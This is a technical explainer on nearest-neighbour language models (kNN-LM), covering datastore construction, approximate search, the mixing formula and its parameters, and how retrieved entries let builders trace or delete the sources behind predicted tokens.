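# Nearest-neighbour language models (kNN-LM): mixing a model's predictions with a datastore, and tracing outputs to sources

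## What a nearest-neighbour language model is

A nearest-neighbour language model is a language model that searches a collection of stored text examples each time it predicts a word. It combines the prediction of an ordinary trained model, called the base model, with a prediction drawn from the stored examples whose preceding text most resembles the current text. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design to improve predictions, along with its usual abbreviation, kNN-LM, where k is the number of examples the system retrieves. The design also interests people who want to know where a model's output comes from, because each retrieved example adds a definite amount of probability to the prediction, and a builder who has recorded the example's position can look up the passage.

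### Tokens, contexts and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by *blue*, *green* or *clear* but not by *refrigerator*. The pieces are called tokens, and a token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Models work with tokens because no list of words is complete. The number of different words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length, and some languages, including Chinese and Thai, do not mark word boundaries with spaces (Jurafsky and Martin, *Words and Tokens*, 2025). A vocabulary of some tens of thousands of tokens can spell out words that did not appear in the model's training data.

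The model writes by picking a token from its distribution, adding it to the text and predicting again. Tracing a sentence to its sources therefore means tracing each of its tokens.

The text that precedes a token is its context. The model converts the context into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed however long the text is (1,024 numbers in the model Khandelwal and colleagues used). The last part of the model turns this vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training makes the vectors useful for prediction, so contexts that call for similar continuations tend to have vectors that are close together. The nearest-neighbour method relies on the distance between vectors to measure how similar two contexts are.

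The standard score for such predictions is perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the text. Take a test text of two tokens. Suppose the model gave the first token that actually occurred a probability of 1/2, and the second 1/8. Then

perplexity = exp(−½ (ln ½ + ln ⅛)) = exp(1.386) = 4.

The model did as well as one that chose evenly among four tokens at each step. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor scores 1. Jurafsky and Martin trained simple word-counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On new articles, a model that ignored the context scored 962, and one that looked at the two preceding words scored 109.

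Jurafsky and Martin warn that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and that a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a real task. Also, if a model assigns zero probability to even one token that appears in a text, its perplexity on the whole text is infinite. This is one reason a kNN-LM mixes two predictions instead of relying on the stored examples alone.

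### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in a store

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn a context into a prediction. The base model of Khandelwal and colleagues had 247 million of them. Each training text shifts many weights slightly, and later texts shift the same weights again. If the finished model gives *Carmen* a high probability after "Bizet's", nobody can tell from the weights which article that prediction came from. A datastore keeps each example as a separate entry, so one can read, add or remove an entry without changing the others.

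Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, point out that teaching new material to a trained network is slow and can erase what it learned earlier, whereas new material can be added to a store immediately without changing the network. But predictors that use only a store did much worse than fully trained networks. They therefore combine the two, relying mainly on the network and using the store for what the network has missed.

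Developers can also divide text between the weights and the datastore by legal risk. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained the weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a datastore that the model retrieves from when it predicts. If an owner objects, the developer can remove a single example from the datastore. Min and colleagues consider such removal infeasible once a model has been trained on the text.

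### Store, search, convert, mix

To build a kNN-LM, one first runs the base model once over a text collection and saves an entry for each token. The entry's key is the vector for the context before the token, and its value is the token itself. Together, the entries form the datastore, so a collection of 103 million tokens gives 103 million entries. The base model's weights do not change.

To predict a token, the base model reads the current context and produces its own next-token distribution and a vector called the query. The system then searches the datastore for the k keys closest to the query (Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024). Each retrieved entry adds to the score of the token stored as its value, and near entries add much more than distant ones. The system scales these scores to sum to one, which gives the neighbour distribution. Any token that isn't the value of a retrieved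 entry gets zero. Finally, the system takes a weighted average of the two distributions, with the mixing weight λ on the neighbour distribution and 1 − λ on the base model's.

A Wikipedia article says that a singer named Gauthier made her operatic debut in Pavia in 1909 "as Micaela in Bizet's" *Carmen*. The base model gave the word *Carmen* a probability of 0.167, and the neighbour distribution gave it 0.624. More than half of that 0.624 came from one sentence in the training text, which says that Gustav Mahler "brought five new operas to the theatre, including Bizet's" *Carmen*. An entry about a London theatre added 0.069, and lower-ranked entries supplied the rest. A passage on a piano piece by another composer, where the word after "Bizet's" was *opera*, put 0.094 on that wrong token. With the neighbour distribution weighted at λ = 0.25, the value that worked best on this Wikipedia collection,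 the final probability of *Carmen* is 0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167, or about 0.28.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the datastore helps most with facts, names, and sentences that nearly duplicate one in the training text.

### Why looking things up might help

In the *Carmen* case, adding the datastore lowered perplexity even though it contained only text the base model had already been trained on. This result is not obvious, because the lookup gave the system no new text.

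A language model represents the context as a vector, then predicts the next token from that vector. Khandelwal and colleagues hypothesise that the first step is easier. Any English speaker, even one who can't name any of Dickens's books, can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same next word. If a model is likewise better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them, it makes sense to have it find similar contexts in the datastore and look up what followed them.

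"Generalization through Memorization" tests whether the datastore helped only because the base model had not memorised enough. A second copy of the model, trained without dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network to discourage rote learning), learned to predict every token of the training text perfectly. Mixing this copy with the original improved perplexity on held-out text by 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. The network could therefore memorise the whole training text, but doing so in its weights did not produce vectors that generalised to new contexts.

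*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) replaced the datastore with a second output layer, a learned table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This layer took as input the same internal vector that had served as the query. Mixing its predictions with the base model's recovered about 55% of the datastore's gain without using any stored examples. A good part of the benefit, at least in this set-up, seems to come from making a second prediction from the base model's own vectors, though the Dickens hypothesis may still explain the rest. This matters for tracing, because a fall in perplexity is weak evidence that particular stored passages supplied knowledge the base model lacked.

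### From caches to a datastore

The method's predecessors, cache models, used only recent text, because a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of *tiger*, which makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Speech-recognition researchers had used cache models since the late 1980s, counting the recent words and mixing the counts into the prediction. Grave, Joulin and Usunier replaced the counts with vectors. Their cache saves a vector for each recent context together with the word that followed, compares the saved vectors with the current one, and mixes the result with the network's prediction. It needs no extra training. This is already most of the kNN-LM procedure, applied to a memory of a few thousand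 words.

Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) independently developed a similar method in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*. Their motivating example was an article that introduces a new person and repeats the name two paragraphs later, which was hard for the networks of the time to predict. Their model can copy a word from a window of recent text or draw one from its vocabulary, and it learns in training how to divide the probability between these two options at each word.

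The next step was the unbounded cache of Grave, Cisse and Joulin, which kept every word the system had read and used approximate search to handle millions of entries. They took a model trained on news from 2007 and tested it on news from 2011. The short cache lowered its perplexity only from 268.8 to 265.2, while the unbounded cache lowered it to 214.3. The test sentences were in shuffled order, which probably explains why recent text helped so little.

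Khandelwal and colleagues built their datastore from a text collection prepared in advance, which may be the training data itself, rather than from the document under test. By 2019 language models used the Transformer architecture, which can copy recent words on its own, and a short cache no longer added much. On the paper's main benchmark, the cache lowered test perplexity from 18.65 to 18.27, while the datastore lowered it to 16.12. The change also matters for tracing, because a datastore entry can point to a source the reader has never seen, whereas a cache entry points to an earlier line of the document the reader already has.

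The kNN-LM method is still in use as a research tool. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) applies it to two versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to test whether a datastore helps a model judge grammar in sentences made of rare words.

### Three meanings of "where did this output come from?"

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call "attribution" an overloaded term, because some researchers use it for finding a source that supports an output and others for finding the training text that caused it. The causal sense divides further with a kNN-LM, and people can mean at least three things when they ask where a token came from.

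Someone tracing an output may want to know which entries the system used. For *Carmen*, the Mahler sentence held 0.356 of the neighbour distribution. Multiplied by the mixing weight, that comes to 0.089 of the final probability of 0.28. These figures are not estimates, because they come from the same calculation that produced the prediction. But an entry can contribute to an output without supporting it. In another published example, the system had to complete the date of a U2 tour, "1997–", with *1998*. One of the entries that counted towards the right answer came from a passage about construction delays in the El Niño winter of 1997–1998, which is no evidence about U2.

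Or they may want to know how the prediction would change if someone deleted an entry without retraining anything. This change, the deletion effect, differs from the amount the entry contributed because the remaining neighbours' weights grow to make up for the missing entry. If the Mahler sentence is deleted, some of its weight goes to other neighbours that also lead to *Carmen*. Ignoring the small weight of the one new entry that joins the list, the neighbour distribution then gives *Carmen* about 0.42, and the final probability drops from 0.28 to 0.23. This drop of about 0.05 is smaller than the 0.089 the entry contributed.

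The most demanding version of the question is what the model would have predicted if the text had never been part of its training. This difference is the retraining effect, and Worledge and colleagues define a source's contribution in this way, by comparison with a model trained without it. The Mahler sentence was in the base model's training text as well as in the datastore. Deleting its datastore entry does not remove the sentence's effect on the weights, and therefore on the base model's own probability of 0.167 for *Carmen* and on every key and query. To measure the retraining effect, one would have to train the model again without the sentence.

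Retraining a model to measure the effect of removing examples takes a lot of compute, even on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to test the removal of 50 examples, one at a time, from GPT2-small's training set of only 1,024 sequences, with results averaged over 50 random seeds to reduce noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls direct checks by retraining computationally prohibitive for large models. Training-data attribution, which tries to predict what a model trained without certain examples would do, therefore has to rely mostly on estimates.

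The difference between the deletion effect and the retraining effect depends on which texts the builder used to train the weights and which went into the datastore. In the original kNN-LM experiments on texts like *Carmen*, the same text was in both, and the two effects can differ a great deal. Min and colleagues' design allows a copyrighted book to be in the datastore without ever having been used to train the weights. If no other copy was in the training text, the book's retraining effect is zero, and deleting its entries removes everything it contributed.

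## Building and searching the datastore

The data saved when building the datastore largely determines what a builder can later trace or delete. The original method saves only what the system needs to make predictions, so anyone who wants to trace outputs has to save more from the start.

### From text to entries

The builder first chooses the text, which should resemble what the system will have to predict. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, gave a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model a datastore of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.63 to 9.74, but rose to 11.33 when the datastore held mathematics textbooks instead.

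The base model then processes the whole collection once, and the builder saves a key and a value for each token. In the Mahler sentence, the vector computed after "including Bizet's" becomes a key, and *Carmen* becomes its value. Entries with the same value stay separate, so a token that occurs 67,000 times in the collection has 67,000 entries.

A model can read only a limited stretch of text at a time, so the builder must cut the collection into windows. A token near the start of a window would have almost no context, and so a poor key. Khandelwal and colleagues worked mainly with WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles totalling 103 million tokens, and gave every token at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text. Their model read 3,072 tokens at a time, so they presumably overlapped the windows and saved keys only from the second half of each.

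Building the datastore takes a fraction of the computation needed for one round of training on the same text. Neulab's public *kNN-transformers* code (2022) has separate commands for saving the datastore, building the search index and evaluating the result. A datastore works only with the model that produced its keys, because another model would produce different keys for the same contexts. If the base model is retrained or replaced, every key has to be computed again.

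### Which vector to use as the key

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Self-attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector at the current position, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Any of the vectors computed along the way could serve as the key, as long as the query is the same kind of vector.

Khandelwal and colleagues tried six vectors from the final layer. They tuned the mixing weight for each and measured perplexity on the WikiText-103 validation set, text held out for tuning.

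| Vector used as key | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No datastore | 17.96 |
| Self-attention input, before normalisation | 17.14 |
| Self-attention input, normalised | 16.76 |
| Feed-forward input, before normalisation | 17.06 |
| Feed-forward input, normalised | 16.06 |
| Model output | 17.07 |
| Model output, normalised | 17.01 |

Every choice helped, but the normalised input to the feed-forward network helped most, lowering perplexity by 1.90. More than half of that gain depended on normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread, possibly because without it two vectors may be far apart only because one is longer. To explain the choice of layer part, Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward network mainly predicts the next token, while self-attention contributes more to representing the context.

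They ran this comparison on one model and one collection. The second-to-last layer showed a similar pattern but slightly worse results. Geng and colleagues kept the same choice for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation*, Tokarchuk, Troshin and Niculae (2025) instead used the output of a translation model because it suited their fine-tuning method. Their preliminary tests, however, slightly favoured the usual choice. Someone starting with a very different base model could repeat the comparison on a small sample before computing billions of keys.

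### Searching without comparing every key

Comparing one query with all 103 million keys of WikiText-103 would take about 105 billion multiplications, and the system needs a new search for every token. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore used Faiss, an open-source search library from Meta. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the known shortcuts for exact search give no advantage when vectors are this long. The practical alternative is approximate search, which is much faster but misses some of the true nearest neighbours.

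Faiss first groups the keys. Khandelwal and colleagues used a sample of one million keys to learn 4,096 cluster centres, which are points chosen so that each key lies close to one of them. Faiss then puts every key in the list for its nearest centre. The lists hold about 25,000 keys on average.

To search, Faiss compares the query with the 4,096 centres, picks the nearest 32, and looks for neighbours only in their lists. If all lists were equally long, the number of comparisons would be

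4,096 + 32 × (103,000,000 ÷ 4,096) ≈ 809,000,

or less than 1% of the datastore. The search misses a close key if that key lies just over the border, in a list that Faiss did not open. Opening more lists finds more of these keys but takes longer.

The best number of clusters grows with the datastore. When Douze and colleagues timed searches over image descriptors, large collections were fastest to search when the number of clusters was roughly 15 to 20 times the square root of the number of entries. For 103 million entries, that would be 150,000 to 200,000 clusters, far more than 4,096. But the image descriptors had only 128 numbers each, so the rule is a starting point for tuning.

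Faiss also compresses the keys, which Khandelwal and colleagues reduced to 64 bytes each. The method, product quantisation, cuts a vector into pieces and learns 256 typical patterns for each piece. It then stores only the number of the closest pattern, which fits in one byte, so 64 bytes can describe 64 pieces of 16 numbers each. By default, Faiss leaves the query uncompressed and compresses the difference between a key and its cluster centre, which is usually more accurate than compressing the key itself.

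Finally, the search returns the k nearest entries it has found, with k = 1,024 in the original experiments. Later papers have reused these settings. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) again used 4,096 clusters, searched 32 of them and stored each key in 64 bytes, although their keys had 1,600 numbers. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* also used Faiss, with k set to 1, 16 and 1,024.

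Douze and colleagues describe another kind of index, a graph that links each key to others, which the search follows from key to key. Graphs suit collections of up to about a million vectors, but they take a long time to build above ten million. The graph indexes in Faiss also do not support removing vectors, which is a serious drawback if the builder may have to delete a source.

### Exact distances and missed entries

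Distances to compressed keys are approximate. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore recomputed the distance to each retrieved entry using the full keys, which improved validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. This corrects the weights of the retrieved entries but cannot recover an entry that the search missed.

Reading the full keys from disk can also be very slow. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) found that a system doing this processed less than one token per second, compared with 277 using approximate distances and 3,847 for the base model alone. Keeping all the keys in memory avoids the disk reads but takes about 200 GB for WikiText-103. The paper and neulab's code both use approximate distances instead.

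A trace based on approximate distances still correctly describes the system's prediction, because the system used those same distances to compute each entry's share. Missed entries are a bigger problem, because the search misses some kinds of text more than others. Nishida and colleagues found that when the right token occurred fewer than ten times in the datastore, it was missing from the retrieved entries more than half of the time, even with 1,024 neighbours. Tokens that occurred at least 100,000 times were almost always retrieved.

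Compression is probably only part of the cause. Rare tokens had larger compression errors, but this error correlated only weakly (−0.20) with the benefit from the datastore across tokens. The keys of rare tokens were also scattered among those of other tokens. A passage containing a rare name may be in the datastore and still not appear in the trace of that name.

### How much space it takes

At two bytes per number, the full keys for WikiText-103 take 103,000,000 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 211 GB. At 64 bytes per key they take 6.6 GB. Larger models make the full keys much bigger, because their vectors are longer. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, who propose replacing the datastore with a trained network, give a figure of 40 TB for 5 billion tokens. The same arithmetic gives:

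| Collection | Entries | Numbers per key | Full keys | Keys at 64 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 1,024 | 211 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Geng and colleagues' general datastore | 610 million | 4,096 | 5.0 TB | 39 GB |
| Wei and colleagues' example | 5 billion | 4,096 | 41 TB | 320 GB |
| A trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 4,096 | 8.2 PB | 64 TB |

A working index is a little larger than the figures in the last column. Geng and colleagues report 44 GB for their 610 million entries, or about 72 bytes each, which would fit a 64-byte key with an 8-byte identifier. The values need a few more bytes per entry. A 64-byte code also describes a long key less accurately than a short one, because each byte has to represent 64 numbers in a 4,096-number key, compared with 16 in a 1,024-number key.

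Shortening the keys before indexing also saves space. To do this, He and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the keys vary most and drops the rest. Cutting WikiText-103 keys from 1,024 numbers to 512 made the system 3.6 times faster and improved test perplexity from 16.65 to 16.40. They leave open why perplexity improved. Below 256 numbers per key, it became much worse.

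Douze and colleagues describe an index of 1.5 trillion vectors, each with 144 numbers compressed to 54 bytes. It occupied about 83 TiB (91 TB), and a search took roughly one second with the work spread over 20 intermediate servers. That may be fast enough for a search engine, but a kNN-LM searches once per token and must generate each token before it can search for the next. For a 500-token answer, the searches alone would take more than eight minutes.

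### What to save for tracing

Each entry in the original design contains only a vector and a token, so it does not identify the document it came from. Faiss returns an integer identifier for each neighbour but does not store information about its source. Tracing a neighbour to its source therefore requires a separate table that maps identifiers to sources.

The medical-image search system in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) numbers vectors in the order they enter the index and uses a single array to map each number to a file name. For text, the table can be even smaller. If the builder numbers the entries in reading order, the table only needs to record where each document begins. For example, if one article starts at entry 41,200,000 and the next at 41,209,000, entry 41,203,377 belongs to the first article, 3,377 tokens after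 its start.

This shortcut fails if someone reorders the entries or renumbers them after a deletion. It is safer to give each entry a permanent identifier and an explicit record of its document and position. At 16 bytes per entry, these records would add 1.6 GB to the WikiText-103 datastore, a quarter of the size of the compressed keys.

The builder should also save each document's licence and version. The licence determines who may use the text and whether the system may show it to a reader. The version matters because web pages change, and a traced sentence may no longer appear in the current one. Saving a copy of the text, split into the same tokens the model processed, avoids this problem.

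Some of this information fits inside the identifier. Faiss allows 63 bits per identifier, and numbering 103 million entries takes 27, which leaves 36. Douze and colleagues suggest using spare bits to store licence types, dates and version numbers, for example. A search can then skip every entry with the wrong licence without consulting a separate table.

The datastore as a whole also needs metadata. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025), a study of search across languages, saved the model name, vector length, index settings and document identifiers with its index. A kNN-LM's metadata should also include the exact version of the base model and the layer that supplied the keys, because both are needed to compute matching queries later or repeat an old trace.

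### Pruning and merging

Large text collections contain a lot of repetition, so He and colleagues tried removing redundant entries. Their most successful method, greedy merging, retrieves the nearest neighbours of each entry in the datastore. If a neighbour has the same value and has not already taken part in a merge, the method deletes it and adds one to a count on the surviving entry. When making a prediction, the system multiplies the surviving entry's score by this count.

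On WikiText-103, merging removed 40% of the entries and made the system 1.6 times faster, while test perplexity rose from 16.65 to 16.86. On a smaller collection of legal text, removing the same fraction raised perplexity from 12.64 to 13.33, perhaps because there was less repetition to remove.

Merging can destroy the record of sources. Suppose three articles contain the words "Bizet's *Carmen*" in similar contexts, and merging leaves one entry with a count of three. The trace now credits one article with the contribution of all three. Deleting the entry at the request of that article's owner also removes what the other two articles contributed, and nothing in the datastore shows the owners of those two that their text was there. *Efficient Machine Translation Domain Adaptation* (2022) applies greedy merging to translation and likewise removes the neighbouring entry.

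The builder can prevent most of this damage by storing the identifiers of the deleted entries with the entry that is kept. Each identifier takes up eight bytes, while deleting a compressed key saves 64. But the list does not restore each original entry's exact share, because the system no longer computes a separate distance for each one. It can only divide the merged share by some rule, such as equal parts.

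He and colleagues also tried replacing each group of similar entries with its average. The averaged keys do not correspond to any passage, and with a datastore one-fifth of the original size, the system predicted worse than the base model alone. Deleting entries at random worked better than averaging. It is also better for tracing outputs, because each remaining entry keeps its own source, although a trace can no longer return a deleted passage.

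### Searching less often, or faster

Many searches do not improve the prediction. On the WikiText-103 validation set, He and colleagues found that in only 39% of cases the neighbour distribution gave the true token at least as much probability as the base model did. They trained a small network to predict from the context how much weight the datastore should get, and skipped the search where that weight was lowest. Skipping half the searches nearly doubled the speed, to 530 tokens per second, with almost no change in perplexity.

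The number of searches that can be skipped depends on how well the base model predicts the text on its own. When a model trained on news had to predict legal text, it needed the datastore far more often, and He and colleagues could skip only 10% of the searches for a similar loss in prediction quality. A token predicted without a search has no retrieval share and can't be traced to datastore entries. The log should record the skip, so that nobody mistakes it for a search that found no useful entries.

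Together, skipping some searches, merging datastore entries and shortening the keys brought the WikiText-103 system to 1,835 tokens per second, 6.6 times its original speed, at a perplexity of 16.67. This was still about half the speed of the base model.

Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, avoid some searches by reusing the results of earlier ones. Their system, RetoMaton, adds to each entry a pointer to the entry that follows it in the text. Suppose a search retrieves the Mahler entry and the system then outputs *Carmen*, that entry's value. The next entry in the Mahler article is likely to be a useful neighbour too, so the system can follow the pointer to it instead of searching again.

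With pointers alone, the system could only continue passages exactly as they appear in the collection. RetoMaton therefore also groups entries with similar keys and shares pointers within each group, so the system can move from one document to another. When too few groups remain, it runs a new search. On WikiText-103, this method avoided 81% of the searches without raising perplexity above that of an ordinary kNN-LM. When Alon and colleagues used the pointers but still searched at every step, perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08.

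The pointers also help with tracing, because they can connect successive tokens to successive places in one passage. In one case, the system searched once and then followed a passage of more than 200 tokens that appeared in two articles about silent films. An entry can add probability through its group without having been among the search results, so a complete trace has to include every contributing entry in the groups the system used.

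*Efficient Machine Translation Domain Adaptation* instead caches the distributions from earlier searches for the current translation and reuses them. The cache must also store the entry identifiers for each distribution. Otherwise, some tokens will have a retrieval share but no entries to trace it to.

More recent work makes each search faster. *LAANN* (2026) proposes a look-ahead search for indexes on disk that takes the overhead of disk reads into account. Tokarchuk and colleagues addressed uneven clusters, which slow down a search because queries tend to land in the longest lists. They fine-tuned the last part of a translation model so that its vectors pointed in more varied directions, which balanced the clusters and made lookups up to five times faster in datastores of more than 10 million entries. It also slightly improved the translations overall. The fine-tuning changes the vectors,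 so it has to come before the builder computes the keys.

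## Computing the mixed prediction and setting its parameters

For each token, the search returns k entries, each with a value and a distance from the query. Two formulas turn these entries into a prediction. The builder has to choose k, the temperature and the mixing weight.

### The two formulas

Number the retrieved entries from 1 to k, and let dᵢ be the distance between the query and the key of entry i. Khandelwal and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance: subtract one vector from the other number by number, square the differences and add them up. With T for the temperature, the weight of entry i is

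wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(−d₁ / T) + exp(−d₂ / T) + … + exp(−dₖ / T)].

The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows, so near entries get more weight than distant ones. Dividing by the total makes the k weights sum to one. The neighbour distribution then adds up the weights of all entries that share a value:

p_kNN(y) = the sum of wᵢ over the retrieved entries whose value is the token y.

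The second formula mixes this with p_LM(y), the base model's probability for the same token:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y).

The original paper's formula had no T, which is the same as setting T = 1, and Xu and colleagues added it. Some papers, including *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (Chiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), use λ to weight the base model's prediction instead of the datastore's, so a λ of 0.25 in one paper can correspond to 0.75 in another.

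The weights depend only on the differences between the distances. Adding 10 to every distance multiplies every exponential by exp(−10/T), which cancels in the division. Because a computer rounds exp(−800) to zero, a program can first subtract the smallest distance from every distance, which avoids the rounding problem without changing the weights. However, the neighbour distribution can be just as concentrated on a few tokens when the nearest key is far away as when it is close. A query about a subject that the datastore lacks still gets k neighbours, and their weights still sum to one.

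### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The context ends in "Bizet's", the search returns four entries, and the temperature is 1.

| Entry | Distance | Value | exp(−distance) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | *Carmen* | 0.368 | 0.474 |
| B | 1.5 | *Carmen* | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| C | 2.0 | *opera* | 0.135 | 0.174 |
| D | 3.0 | *first* | 0.050 | 0.064 |

The exponentials add up to 0.776, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. Entries A and B have the same value, so p_kNN(*Carmen*) = 0.474 + 0.287 = 0.761. If the base model gives *Carmen* a probability of 0.20 and λ is 0.25, the result is

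p(*Carmen*) = 0.25 × 0.761 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.340.

Changing the temperature or the mixing weight changes the answer a good deal, even though the search has returned the same four entries:

| Temperature | Weights of A, B, C, D | p_kNN(*Carmen*) | p(*Carmen*), λ = 0.25 | p(*Carmen*), λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.657, 0.242, 0.089, 0.012 | 0.899 | 0.375 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 0.474, 0.287, 0.174, 0.064 | 0.761 | 0.340 | 0.565 |
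| 2 | 0.363, 0.283, 0.220, 0.134 | 0.646 | 0.312 | 0.490 |

At a very high temperature, each entry would have a weight of about 1/4, and p_kNN(*Carmen*) would be close to 0.5, the fraction of entries with that value. At a temperature near zero, entry A would get nearly all the weight. A token that appears in none of the four entries has a mixed probability of 1 − λ times its base-model probability.

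### How peaked the neighbour distribution becomes

Real distances often differ by much more than those in the example. In one case from Khandelwal and colleagues, the test text was about a New Zealand rugby tour, and the next word after "Having made a significant impact on the" was *development*. An entry from a passage about the team's captain got a weight of 0.998. The next entry listed, about an Australian rugby club, got 0.00012, roughly 8,300 times less. At a temperature of 1, a difference in distance of only about 9 produces this ratio, because exp(9) is about 8,100.

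Other contexts give a much flatter distribution. One sentence about a mushroom began "In age, it". The four entries listed for that context had weights of 0.031, 0.029, 0.028 and 0.018, and each had a different value. Many verbs could follow, and no passage in the datastore was especially close.

Larger base models tend to produce more peaked neighbour distributions. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a small network to imitate these distributions, reports the average probability of the top token as 50% with GPT-2-small and 93.48% with GPT-2-Large, although both retrieved 1,024 neighbours. Typically only two or three of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary had any probability. Cao and colleagues suggest that larger models have longer vectors, which make differences in distance more pronounced, and that they separate the meanings of contexts better, so the neighbours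 more often share the same next token. Fine-tuning a model on the subject matter sharpened the distribution further.

Some datastores produce distributions spread over many more than two or three tokens. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) built neighbour distributions from a collection of 207 billion tokens, with keys from a model of 6.9 billion weights. After they dropped negligible probabilities, each distribution had about 65 tokens on average. A more varied collection, stronger compression of the keys or a different temperature could each explain part of the difference.

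A peaked neighbour distribution limits how much the base model can correct. If the neighbour distribution puts 0.93 on one token and λ is 0.25, that token's final probability is at least 0.23, however unlikely the base model considers it. A higher temperature reduces this effect by flattening the neighbour distribution. Cao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the two smaller GPT-2 models and 13 for the two larger ones in their comparison with an ordinary kNN-LM. At a temperature of 13, the 8,300-fold ratio in the rugby example would shrink to about 2.

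### What the mixing weight can gain and lose

Subtracting p_LM(y) from both sides of the second formula gives

p(y) − p_LM(y) = λ · [p_kNN(y) − p_LM(y)].

Mixing therefore helps with a token exactly when the neighbour distribution gives it more probability than the base model does. On WikiText-103, He and colleagues found that this is true of only a minority of tokens, yet mixing still improves overall perplexity.

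This is possible because mixing can lower a true token's probability only by a limited amount. At λ = 0.25, even a token that no neighbour has as a value keeps three quarters of its base probability. Its log probability, which is what perplexity depends on, falls by ln(4/3), or 0.29. The gain can be far larger. In another of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, about ceremonies on Anzac Day, the true token *honour* had a probability of 0.025 from the base model and 0.995 from the neighbours. The mixture gives it 0.267, a gain of ln(10.7), or 2.37, which is enough to offset eight of the largest possible losses.

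A higher λ raises both the gains and the possible losses. At λ = 0.9, a true token that the search misses keeps only a tenth of its base probability, which increases its log loss by 2.30 nats. A λ this high makes sense only when the neighbours are usually right.

### Tuning on held-out text

To choose the parameters, the builder needs text that resembles what the system will predict but is not in the datastore. If the tuning text is in the datastore, each query finds its own entry at a distance of zero, with the right answer as its value, so the best λ looks much higher than it really is. Near-duplicates between the tuning text and the datastore probably cause a milder version of this problem. The base model may also have overfitted to text in the datastore, as He and colleagues point out.

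Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, make tuning efficient by running every search on the held-out text once and saving the queries, retrieved entries and distances. The searches take hours, but testing each setting of λ then needs only arithmetic on the saved numbers. Trying values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 took them less than five minutes, even for a version with many separate λs. The saved numbers can also be reused to test other temperatures or a smaller k, which needs only the first part of each list. Storing 1,024 four-byte distances for each of the 217,000 tokens in the WikiText-103 validation set takes less than 1 GB.

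**The mixing weight.** Khandelwal and colleagues found that λ = 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103, where the datastore held the base model's training text. When they gave a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore of books and tested it on books, the best value was 0.65. For a news model tested on legal text by He and colleagues, 0.9 worked best. On the legal text, the neighbour distribution matched or beat the base model on 76% of tokens, compared with 39% on WikiText-103. The best λ also grew with the size of the datastore, presumably because a larger datastore is more likely to contain a close match.

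The best λ also depends on the quality of the keys, so a value taken from another paper is only a starting point. When Xu and colleagues took the keys from the output of the final feed-forward network instead of its input, the best λ fell from 0.27 to 0.07.

**The number of neighbours.** On WikiText-103, perplexity kept improving up to k = 1,024, the largest value Khandelwal and colleagues tried, but most of the gain came early. Drozdov and colleagues tuned λ separately for four values of k:

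| Neighbours retrieved | Best fixed λ | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 17.96 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 17.10 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 16.66 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 16.06 |

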